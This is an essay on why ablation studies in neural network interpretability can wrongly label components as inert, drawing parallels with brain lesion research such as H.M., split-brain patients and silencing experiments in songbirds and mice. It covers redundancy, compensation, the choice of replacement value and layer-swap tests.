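# What ablation misses about neural network components that seem idle: lessons from brain lesion studies

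## Background: lesions, ablation and the claim that a component is inert

Ablation is a way of studying a trained neural network by removing part of it. A researcher replaces the output of one component (a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer) with an uninformative value while the network runs, then looks at what changes in the network's answer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do from their internal workings. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) names circuit discovery, attribution and the evaluation of unlearning (checking that a model has lost some piece of knowledge) as tasks in which researchers infer a component's contribution from ablations.

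Ablating a component often changes nothing measurable, which is called a null result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites several studies in which removing many attention heads or layers from transformers, the network design behind today's language models, did little harm. It is easy to conclude that such a component is inert, meaning that it makes no difference to the output.

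Neurologists and psychologists have inferred function from the effects of brain damage since the nineteenth century, so they have had much longer than interpretability researchers to learn where this inference fails. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the parallel in some detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and argue that interpretability is running into inferential problems that neuroscience met earlier.

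### From deficit to function

In the classic lesion study, a patient loses an ability after damage to part of the brain, and the investigator infers that the damaged part was involved in that ability. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known twentieth-century case, the patient H.M. After surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, he had severe trouble forming new memories. Psychologists concluded that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in forming them. The method is attractive because it gives causal evidence, showing what happens to a task without the region, whereas a brain scan can show that the region is active during the task.

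In a more careful design, investigators look for a double dissociation: damage to region *a* disturbs function A and leaves B alone, while damage to region *b* disturbs B and leaves A alone (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016, *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*). If they find one, they credit A to *a* and B to *b*. Half of this evidence consists of null results, since "leaves B alone" means that the lesion produced no detectable deficit in B.

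Going from a damaged brain to a normal one takes an assumption. Alfonso Caramazza, who set out the logic of the field in the 1980s, named it transparency; Max Coltheart later used the word subtractivity for what is in effect the same idea. Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, quote both. In Coltheart's version, if one draws the mind as boxes joined by arrows, damage can impair or delete boxes and arrows but cannot add any. Caramazza put it in a formula:

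M* = M + L

Here M is the normal cognitive system, M* is the damaged one, and L is the lesion, understood as a local change. If M* differs from M only by that change, the investigator can observe the patient's performance, work out M*, and reason back to M.

Martha Farah challenged a closely related idea, the "locality" assumption that undamaged components go on working as they did before the damage. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, describes it more bluntly as more or less equating a structure's function with the defects that follow its loss. Farah's *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994) argues that locality is probably not correct in general, because it depends on components working in isolation, and she thought human information processing was graded, distributed and interactive.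 She reinterpreted three well-known impairments (of knowledge about living things, of disengaging visual attention and of overt face recognition) and argued that, in each case, dropping the locality assumption gives a more plausible picture of the normal mind.

Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, were harsher and called transparency "patently false". Most connections between cortical areas run in both directions, so damage in one area disturbs the inputs of others. Their patient RV, who had a lesion in the left frontal lobe, illustrates the problem. When shapes consisted of filled cells in a grid, RV took longer to compare them as they grew more complex. This effect vanished when the experimenters removed the grid lines, and it did not return when they laid random clutter over the shapes, which counts against the obvious diagnosis of a damaged "feature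 encoder". Kosslyn and Intriligator proposed instead that the lesion had slowed the usual shape system, so that the answer now came from a second, intact system, which codes locations and had been working all along but is normally too slow to matter.

Subtractivity still has defenders. Caramazza argued pragmatically that the inferences are justified if they lead to real insight, and in some cases they seem to have done so. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports on JB, a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory for speech sounds, and concludes that subtraction works at least in that domain. Fischer-Baum and Campana add that critics had not clearly separated changes in brain activity from changes in cognitive functions. Scans after a stroke often show new patterns of activity, but these need not mean that the set of cognitive functions has changed. A patient who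 reads with the right hemisphere after losing the left-hemisphere pathway may be relying on a weaker route that existed before the stroke, in which case the system has gained nothing new and subtractivity holds.

That defence seems sound to me as far as deficits go, but it does nothing for null results.

Suppose a person normally reads using a left-hemisphere route but also has a right-hemisphere route that can take over. If a lesion destroys the left route, the person may still manage to read, even though the lesion removed the route they had been using. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the left route did nothing, even if subtractivity holds, meaning that the lesion only removed components and added none.

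### What an ablation measures in a transformer

Networks allow a much cleaner version of the experiment, and following it takes a little of the machinery. A transformer language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every candidate next token. At each token position it keeps a running sum, the residual stream, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this as

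zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ is what that layer's attention part adds and mₗ is what its MLP part adds. The attention part consists of several attention heads side by side, and they alone carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately.

After the last layer comes normalisation. The model divides the final stream z by σ, a measure of its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Writing G for those factors and W for the matrix that converts the stream into one score per candidate token, the scores are

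logits = (z / σ) · G · W

and a last step turns these logits into probabilities. Since z is a sum of what every component added, each logit is a sum of contributions too, so long as σ stays fixed. This is why one can ask how much a single head contributed to a single answer.

To ablate a component C, the researcher runs the model on an input x but overwrites C's output with a replacement value r. The notation for this, borrowed from the study of causation, is do(C = r). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual replacements: zero, the component's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or the value it takes on a different input (resample ablation). Let Y(x) be whatever the researcher measures in the intact model, the one with nothing removed. McGrath and colleagues used the logit of the token that the model ranks first. The total effect of the ablation is

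TE = Y(x | do(C = r)) − Y(x)

with all later components free to respond to the change. This is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect holds everything else still:

DE = Y(x | do(C = r, M = M(x))) − Y(x)

M stands for all the other components, and M = M(x) means that each keeps its value from the intact run. For a component that writes c into the final position's stream, with σ held fixed, the direct effect on the logit of token i is the i-th entry of ((r − c) / σ) · G · W.

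The direct and total effects of an ablation can differ widely, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head B reads A's output and adds another 2. Replacing A's output with zero has a direct effect of −2, but B also stops adding its 2, so the total effect is −4. If B instead adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing, the direct effect of removing A is still −2, but the total effect is 0. In general, with σ fixed, the total effect equals the direct effect plus all the changes in what later components add to the logit. A total effect of zero can therefore mean either that the ablation changed nothing or that the changes cancelled out.

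The second version of B is a simplified example of self-repair, in which a network compensates for an ablation during a single run. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a real language model, and they caution against taking a weak ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant. The direct effect alone can't show whether a component is important either. In the same model, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because those layers affect the output through later layers.

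### Why "no deficit" is weaker evidence than "deficit"

One good case of a deficit after a part is removed is enough to show that removing it matters in at least one situation. A part is inert only if removing it matters in no situation, or in none within some range, and a single null result covers only the situation tested.

Positive results can be hard to interpret too. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that a lesion that impairs an ability shows that the damage is sufficient to impair it, but not that the same damage lies behind every such impairment. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* examines how much of an ablation's effect any disturbance of the same size, at the same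 place, would have produced. These doubts are mostly about what an observed deficit means, whereas the doubt about a null result is whether there was a difference to find.

In the counterfactual theory of causation associated with David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Lewis noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller (2024) applies this to interpretability in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, arguing that a method that removes causes one at a time will systematically miss them when several could each have produced the effect alone.

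If the model still answers correctly without component C, this null result does show that the rest of the model is adequate for that answer. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, quote the neuroscientist Paul Grobstein as saying that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour, but not necessary. They think he goes too far, since necessity can sometimes be established, for instance where the relation between lesion and symptom varies neither over time nor between people. Even so, showing that the rest is enough is much weaker than showing that the removed part was doing nothing. Medical researchers tend to make this distinction. *A Lesion-Proof Brain?* describes CG, a stroke patient with extensive damage and widely preserved abilities, and treats her as a puzzle about resilience, without proposing that the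 tissue she lost had been idle.

### Two switches and one lamp

The difficulty appears even in a network of two components, a and b. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and the output is y = a OR b, so y is 1 if at least one of them is on. Suppose an input turns both on, and "removing" a component means setting it to 0.

| Removed | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
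| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two components, a and b, are redundant if each can support the same function without the other. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an investigator who tests one component at a time will label both inert, and someone who removes both on that basis will destroy the function. Watching b for signs of compensation would not expose the error, because b does the same thing whether or not a is present. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs less trivial cases, with two or more carriers of a decision. Patching any one carrier flips the decision, but ablating any one leaves it unchanged, even though there is no repair mechanism.

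Seghier and Price describe the brain in the same Boolean terms. If either of two regions can support a function, a symptom requires damage to both, and the absence of a symptom implies only that at least one region survives.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the junctions inside a model into three kinds: OR gates (the output is on if any input is on), AND gates (the output is on only if every input is on) and ADDER gates (the inputs sum). They prove that standard ablation, which starts from a normal run and knocks components out, recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but cannot recover complete OR gates. The reverse method starts from a corrupted run and restores components. If both inputs to an OR gate are off, restoring one switches the output from 0 to 1, which shows that this input can drive the output. The reverse method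 fails on AND gates, because restoring one of two inputs doesn't change the output. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined several routes to the same function.

The other remedy is joint ablation, which means removing components together, but the number of combinations is an obstacle. Zavaglia and colleagues point out that, strictly, one can infer the contributions of brain regions correctly only from all combinations of intact and injured regions. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n regions, so the eight regions they studied in each hemisphere give 256, and the 144 attention heads of a small language model give about 2 × 10⁴³.

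### The claim written out in full

In the same toy network, whether component a seems inert depends on the input and on what the investigator records. Removing a did not change the output when b was on, but it flips the output on an input that leaves b off. To see why the recording matters, suppose the network computes the sum a + b and answers "yes" whenever the sum is at least 1. With both components on, removing a cuts the sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the answer at "yes", so an investigator who records only the answer misses that the sum has halved. In a language model, the sum would be a logit and the "yes" would be the top-ranked token.

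The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. If a is on for every test input, its average is 1, so mean ablation replaces 1 with 1. Ablating both components this way could leave the output unchanged, even though a determines the output once b is gone.

A claim of inertness therefore has at least four qualifiers, and a tolerance besides. Component C is inert for a set of inputs D, a measure Y, a replacement r and a state s of the other components S if, for every x in D,

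|Y(x | do(C = r, S = s)) − Y(x | do(S = s))| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change one is willing to ignore. In most studies s is simply the intact state, and the formula reduces to a small total effect. Many studies are weaker still, because they average over D, and an average can be near zero while individual inputs change a great deal. The tolerance is a choice too. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a task), prunes any connection whose replacement moves the task measure by less than a threshold set in advance.

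*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution unstated, although the result depends on them. "Head 7 does nothing" then reads as a claim about all inputs, measures and network states, even though the evidence comes from one combination of them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the last qualifier unusually seriously. Its method splits a model's weights into small pieces and estimates which of them matter for each input. The output must survive the full or partial removal of any subset of the supposedly unimportant pieces, not just the removal of all of them at once. Nobody can try every subset, so the procedure tests some partial removals at random and uses optimisation to search for the most harmful combination. Under that rule, a and b could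 not both count as unimportant, because the search would soon find the case in which both are missing.

### Seven ways to get a null result

When an ablation changes nothing, inertness is one explanation among several:

- The component has no function. It contributes nothing that any later part of the network uses.
- The removal was incomplete or unsuitable, so the information was still there afterwards. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined a common procedure in which researchers train a probe (a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a model's activations) and then delete the direction it found. A new probe, trained after the deletion, recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. With a more thorough erasure, representations that had looked causally inert turned out to carry most of the task.
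- The test was the wrong one, and did not call on what the component does. Surgeons who cut the corpus callosum, the great bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, at first saw strikingly little change.
- The component matters only rarely, on inputs or in circumstances that the test set did not contain.
- The measure was too coarse. Kosslyn and Intriligator remark that someone who counts only errors might give a clean bill of health to a patient who takes ten times longer than normal to respond.
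- Other parts compensated, changing what they do in response to the loss.
- Another part was redundant with it and carried on as before, as b does for a.

Compensation and redundancy look the same in a network's behavior, and people often confuse them. Compensation can be detected by comparing the surviving components' outputs in the intact and ablated runs, which will differ. Pure redundancy causes no such difference, so detecting it requires removing both parts or starting from a state in which both are off. The distinction can also be less sharp than the names suggest. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on in response to damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

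Several of these explanations can be true at once. A component might have a redundant partner and also matter only on rare inputs. Ablating both components on ordinary text would then still show no effect. So ruling out one explanation does not by itself make it likely that the component has no function.

### What hangs on the verdict

How many of the rivals one has to exclude depends on what one means to do next.

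Pruning, which removes parts to make a model smaller or faster, requires the weakest claim about a component. An engineer can prune a head without knowing why the model manages without it, and if the head is a spare copy, that is a good reason to cut it. But the engineer does need to test the model with all the pruned parts removed together, on the kind of inputs it will meet in use, because parts that are harmless to remove one at a time may not be harmless to remove together. Surgeons face the same problem. Before operating for epilepsy or a tumour, they may stimulate a site to disrupt it briefly, and spare it if an ability fails. Seghier and Price warn that sparing that site does not guarantee that the patient will have no symptoms when the operation removes other areas.

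Mueller grants that knowing which components directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model, but thinks that predicting how the model will generalise requires knowing more of its causal structure. Chen and colleagues define two standards for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when run alone, and complete if it contains all the important routes, so that removing it ruins the model's performance on the task. The smallest faithful circuit keeps only one input of each OR gate, and which one depends on the search. Two researchers could therefore publish different faithful circuits for the same behaviour, each leaving out as inert what the other presents as the mechanism. An explanation of the behaviour must also account for redundancy and compensation, so a null result that hasn't ruled them out is a poor reason to omit a component.

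A safety audit needs the strongest claim of inertness. An auditor who stops examining a component because it seems inert assumes that it will stay inert on inputs outside the test set, including inputs chosen to cause trouble, and after later training has changed the components around it. This extends the formula's qualifiers, D for the inputs and S for the surrounding components, well beyond what anyone has measured. An engineer who wrongly treats a rarely used component as inert loses only a little accuracy on unusual inputs, but those inputs may be the reason for the audit.

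## Choose how to remove the component

The result of a removal experiment depends partly on the method of removal. Neuroscientists can destroy a brain area or silence it for an hour, and the two methods sometimes give opposite results for the same area. Similarly, interpretability researchers must choose a value to replace a network component's output, and the component can look essential with one value and idle with another.

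### Silencing an area or destroying it

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions in rats and zebra finches. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Performance dropped sharply in five rats when the experimenters injected their motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons for a few hours. But in an earlier study, rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed the same skill normally five to ten days after surgery. One rat did badly under muscimol, but a later lesion had no effect on its performance ten days after the operation. The drug did more harm than the lesions even though it probably reached far less tissue than they destroyed.

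In the finches, the target was Nif, a small area that sends excitatory input to HVC, an area thought to generate the song's timing. Birds with Nif destroyed on both sides resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much as before. But muscimol in Nif reduced the song within about 20 minutes to variable, unstructured sounds like those of birds that have lost HVC. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

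To see what happened in the missing two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song returned to its old form by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC returned by the third. Relearning could not explain the recovery, because the birds with lesions on both sides had sung normally from their first songs after the lesions. Otchy and colleagues think that HVC neurons need a certain level of excitation to fire, that the sudden loss of Nif leaves many of them below that level, and that they then adjust their own excitability. A simulated chain of neurons that adjusted in this way recovered similarly, though other mechanisms remain possible.

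They call a circuit "instructive" if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and cannot get elsewhere, and "permissive" if the behaviour needs the circuit's activity at that moment but none of its information. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song. Its sudden loss disrupted activity in HVC and degraded the song at first, so it isn't inert, but an investigator who first tested the birds on day two would have seen no effect.

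Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that a brain area was merely permissive. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterexample in mice that had to detect faint visual patterns. Silencing the primary visual cortex with light on a third of the trials severely impaired them. The experimenters then kept the area silenced throughout each daily session for six days, and the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. When the experimenters went back to silencing only some trials, the deficit returned within the same session. If other areas had merely adjusted to the lost input, the mice should have stayed resistant to the silencing. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex normally does this task and that mice can switch to another route when it stays off. Removing a component may therefore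 have no effect after a period of adaptation, even if that component normally does the task.

Ordinary ablation in a network is closer to silencing a brain area with muscimol than to making a lesion and testing a week later, because the weights stay fixed and later layers cannot adjust through learning. This makes some deficits misleading, as with Nif, but it also rules out slow relearning as an explanation for a null result. If the model is trained further after the ablation, finding no deficit is weaker evidence that the component is inert.

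### Removing too little or too much

Both errors occurred in the most famous lesion case, that of the patient H.M. Bell and Bultitude (2018) note in *Methods matter* that a post-mortem examination of his brain found surviving sections of the hippocampus and amygdala, whose loss was supposed to explain his amnesia. The examination also found damage to the white matter, the fibres that connect brain areas.

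Damaged fibres misled researchers about the orbitofrontal cortex for years. After surgeons removed the area by suction, monkeys were poor at reversal learning, in which the animal must learn that a previously unrewarded object now brings the reward. But suction also cuts fibres that pass through the area on their way to other areas. When experimenters instead injected a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres, the monkeys could still do reversal learning. A small suction lesion aimed at the fibres then reproduced the deficit. The monkeys with toxin lesions did fail to devalue a food after eating their fill of it, which shows that the toxin had worked despite the null result on reversal learning, and that the area was not idle.

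The opposite error is to leave too much behind. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, review experiments on the auditory cortex and warn that a spared portion of an area can support part of a behaviour, leading investigators to underrate the area. Reversible methods usually leave some activity too. For example, sustained light cut the average firing rate in the visual cortex of Quintana and colleagues' mice by 76%.

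Software can overwrite a single attention head, so a network ablation need not remove anything else. But overwriting the residual stream at some layer also removes what every earlier component wrote to it. For null results, the more common worry is that the ablation removed too little. Jiang's new probes, for example, recovered information that a deletion was supposed to have erased.

### Four replacement values

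Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure damage by how far the model's predicted probabilities move from those of the intact model. The usual measure of this difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let g(r) be the average damage, over a set of inputs D, from fixing a component's output at r, and let C(x) be the component's normal output on input x. The damage is then g(0) for zero ablation, g(mean of C) for mean ablation, and the average of g(C(x′)) over randomly drawn inputs x′ for resample ablation. Li and Janson add a fourth method, optimal ablation, which fixes the output at the value of r that minimizes g(r).

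In all four methods, the replacement carries no information about the current input. The minimum of g can't exceed any particular value of g or any average of its values, so optimal ablation gives the smallest measured effect if the search finds that minimum.

Li and Janson argue that the smallest effect is the right one to report. Replacing a component's output can do harm through "deletion", which removes information the model needed, or "spoofing", which inserts false information. Suppose a model has two possible answers and relies entirely on one component to distinguish between them. Without that information, it should give each answer a probability of one half, but if it receives the component's output from the other input, it will give the wrong answer a probability of one. All total removals delete the same information, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

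That extra damage can account for most of the measured effect. Li and Janson tested the 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation.

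A made-up example shows how the removal method can change whether a component seems idle. Component P outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the rest, and the model answers correctly whenever P's output is at least 3. Component Q helps choose between two equally common answers by outputting +3 for the first and −3 for the second. A partner component outputs +2 or −2 for the same answer as Q, and the sign of their sum determines the model's answer.

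| Replacement | Accuracy without P | Accuracy without Q |
|---|---|---|
| none (intact) | 100% | 100% |
| zero | 0% | 100% |
| mean | 100% | 100% |
| resample | 100% | 50% |
| optimal | 100% | 100% |

P looks essential under zero ablation and idle under the other three methods. Its role resembles that of Nif, because later stages need P's level but not the information in it. Q looks idle under three methods because its partner's vote is enough. Resample ablation reveals an effect only because a wrong vote from Q outweighs a right vote from the partner. Both components would look inert under mean and optimal ablation.

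The mean can also be a bad replacement because the component may never output it. Suppose a component outputs only +2 or −2, with a mean of 0, and a later layer responds to the size of that number but ignores its sign. Mean ablation will disrupt that layer, while replacing the output with either normal value would not.

The choice may matter less for whole circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation across five models and six tasks, and the two correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs. But those circuits are sets of components that the researchers selected for their large effects, so the result is weak evidence about a single component with an effect near zero. For single components in GPT-2-small, zero ablation's ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement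 from a near-copy of the sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the counterfactual ranking.

### Values outside the normal range

Later layers are trained on the outputs that earlier layers normally produce. If a component usually adds a large constant to the residual stream, setting it to zero gives every later layer an input unlike those in training. It also changes the overall magnitude that normalisation divides by. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in this way. Its method had to keep more components to preserve performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

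Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use the term "divergent representation" for an internal state outside the range that natural inputs produce. Such states are hard to avoid, even when the replacement values are normal. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues also checked three intervention methods that researchers use on real models, and all three produced divergent states.

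Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. The dangerous kind switches on a pathway that natural inputs leave off. Grant and colleagues built a toy network to show how. It has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

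u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). On all four, u₃ is 0. The network then scores three possible answers, and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter:

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + v − 1

Here v is a number that depends on the context. To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the input (0, 0, 1, 0). This makes u₁ and u₂ 0 and u₃ 0.5. The scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C. While v is low, the network outputs A as intended, but it does so through u₃, which no natural input activates. Once v passes 0.75, the output becomes C. With the same weights and no intervention, this input would not yield C until v passed 1.25. Grant and colleagues call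 this a "dormant behavioral change", in which the intervention looks safe in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others.

An ablation in the same network can do this too. The third input, h₃, is 1 on every natural example. Setting it to zero while v is 0 leaves all four answers correct, which is a null result. But it also raises u₃ from 0 to 1 on both class A examples. For (1, 0, 1, 0), the score for A is now 0.75 and the score for C is v, so the answer again flips to C when v passes 0.75 instead of 1.25. Mean ablation would replace 1 with 1 and change nothing in any context.

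h₃ carries no information about the class, but its constant value keeps u₃ switched off. A test with v at 0 misses this effect under either method. If a later test reveals the flip to C, it would still be wrong to infer that h₃ normally helps decide between A and C, because the flip depends on an internal state that the intact network never enters with these inputs.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves internal states from their natural range and repeating the intervention in different contexts, though they admit that nobody can test every context. They also trained one kind of intervention to keep internal states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this training reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not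 rule it out.

### Replacing a layer and interchanging two

Researchers who want to remove whole layers often look first for "redundant" or "equivalent" layers, but those words can refer to different experiments. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two. In replacement, the experimenter copies the weights of layer j into layer i, so j's computation runs twice and i's is gone. In interchange, the experimenter swaps the two layers, and both still run. Each test measures the change in next-token probabilities, again by KL divergence, and a small change counts as a sign of redundancy.

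Garcia then deleted the layers each test ranked most redundant and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text. The random column shows the result for one arbitrary choice of layers in each case.

| Model and number of layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one | +2.5% (layer 17) | +11.2% (layer 32) | +6.6% |
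| Qwen3-8B, three | +10.2% | +48.1% | +17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | +9.2% (layer 25) | +9.2% (layer 11) | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | +40.3% | +39.1% | +40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers that replacement marked as redundant did more damage than deleting layers picked at random. (The +10.2% for interchange comes from picking all three layers within one cluster of similar layers, and spreading them out gave +15.3%.) On Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests marked different layers, but deleting either set did the same damage, and with three layers gone neither test did appreciably better than the random choice. Results on Pythia-1.4B were more like Qwen's, with +9.8% against +18.0% for one layer, while on GPT-2-Medium the two tests gave largely the same results. Garcia advises running both tests on the model in question before deleting anything, since neither a model's type of positional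 encoding nor the way its attention heads share weights predicted which pattern it would follow.

Neither test is enough to show that a layer is inert. A low interchange score means that the order of two layers hardly matters, and a low replacement score means that one layer's weights can perform the other's function. Two layers that each perform the same essential step could score low on both tests. Readers who are told that a layer is redundant need to know whether the researchers overwrote it, moved it or removed it.

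### Choosing a replacement and checking the removal

The right replacement depends on the claim.

| Replacement | What a null result supports, on the inputs tested | What else could cause a deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The model can do without the component's output altogether | A value outside the normal range |
| Mean | The average output does as well as the real one | An average that the component never produces |
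| Resample | Outputs from other inputs do as well | False information about the input |
| Optimal | Some constant does as well | A search that missed the best constant |

For pruning, zero ablation is the natural test, because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream. An engineer who can leave a fixed constant in the component's place can use the mean or the optimal value. Optimal ablation suits the claim that a component carries no information the task needs, and a deficit under it is hard to dismiss, since every other constant does at least as much harm. It is too forgiving for the stronger claim that a component does nothing, because the constant may itself contribute to performance. To support that claim, the component should pass both zero ablation, which would catch P, and resample ablation, which would catch Q. A component that does contribute could still pass both if it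 has a redundant partner whose contribution is large enough to outweigh the false one introduced by resampling.

Random controls show whether an effect is specific to the component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes a random set of components with the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit, and subtracts the damage this does. As a similar control in mice, Quintana and colleagues destroyed a touch area instead of the visual cortex and found a far smaller visual deficit. If neither the component nor the random ones show an effect, the test may be too easy to reveal one, and the researcher should use the same inputs to ablate a component that is known to matter. If that does no harm either, the null result gives no information about the original component.

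The intervention itself is also worth checking. Quintana and colleagues shone their light on mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, to make sure that the light alone did not affect performance. The equivalent in a network is to overwrite a component with its own normal output, which should leave the model's answer unchanged.

When a removal fails, information that should be gone usually remains. The simplest check is whether the replacement still varies with the input. In counterfactual ablation it does, because the near-copy shares most of its words with the original, so Li and Janson class it as only a partial removal. Failures of mean ablation can be harder to see. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position. If only one prompt in the set is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value, and ablating the component at that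 position changes nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions into one average. If a researcher has tried to erase a particular piece of information rather than a whole component, they can check for it by training a new probe on what remains, as Jiang did.

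## Choose tests that could reveal the function

Even a complete, clean removal can produce no deficit if the test doesn't require the missing part. The standard example is the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres and has over 200 million fibres, according to Sperry's *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*. Surgeons cut it to control severe epilepsy, and for about two decades neurologists believed that this had almost no effect on behaviour.

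### Two decades of null results

In the 1940s Akelaitis and his co-workers examined more than two dozen patients after surgeons had partly or completely cut the corpus callosum. *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), a handbook chapter, reports that his wide variety of tests revealed no consistent problem that he could attribute to the cut. Earlier doctors had blamed callosal damage for symptoms such as failing to recognise objects by touch with one hand. After Akelaitis, it seemed more reasonable to blame injury to the surrounding tissue. Animal experiments had found no symptoms either, but neurologists could not explain why such a large structure should do so little.

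Roger Sperry's laboratory at Caltech designed experiments around what the callosum might do. If it carries information between the hemispheres, cutting it should matter when one hemisphere needs something that only the other has learned. This rarely happens in a normal animal, because each eye supplies both hemispheres. Sperry's group therefore also cut the optic chiasm, where fibres from the two eyes cross, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe the results in cats and monkeys. The animals learned a task with one eye covered, then attempted it using only the eye that had been covered. Those with only the chiasm cut did well with either eye. Those that also had the callosum and the smaller fibre bundles joining the hemispheres cut failed with the untrained eye. They could then relearn the task through that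 eye, which showed that the second hemisphere was capable of the task but had no access to what the first had learned.

Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962) reported in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* that early tests of a 48-year-old war veteran tended to support the findings from animals. His optic chiasm was intact, so Gazzaniga needed another way to confine a picture to one hemisphere. As long as the eyes stay still, each half of the visual field projects to the opposite hemisphere. Gazzaniga flashed pictures to one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for an eye movement to spread the information to the other hemisphere. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak. Patients could name what appeared on the right but not what appeared on the left, though they could point to the matching object with the left hand.

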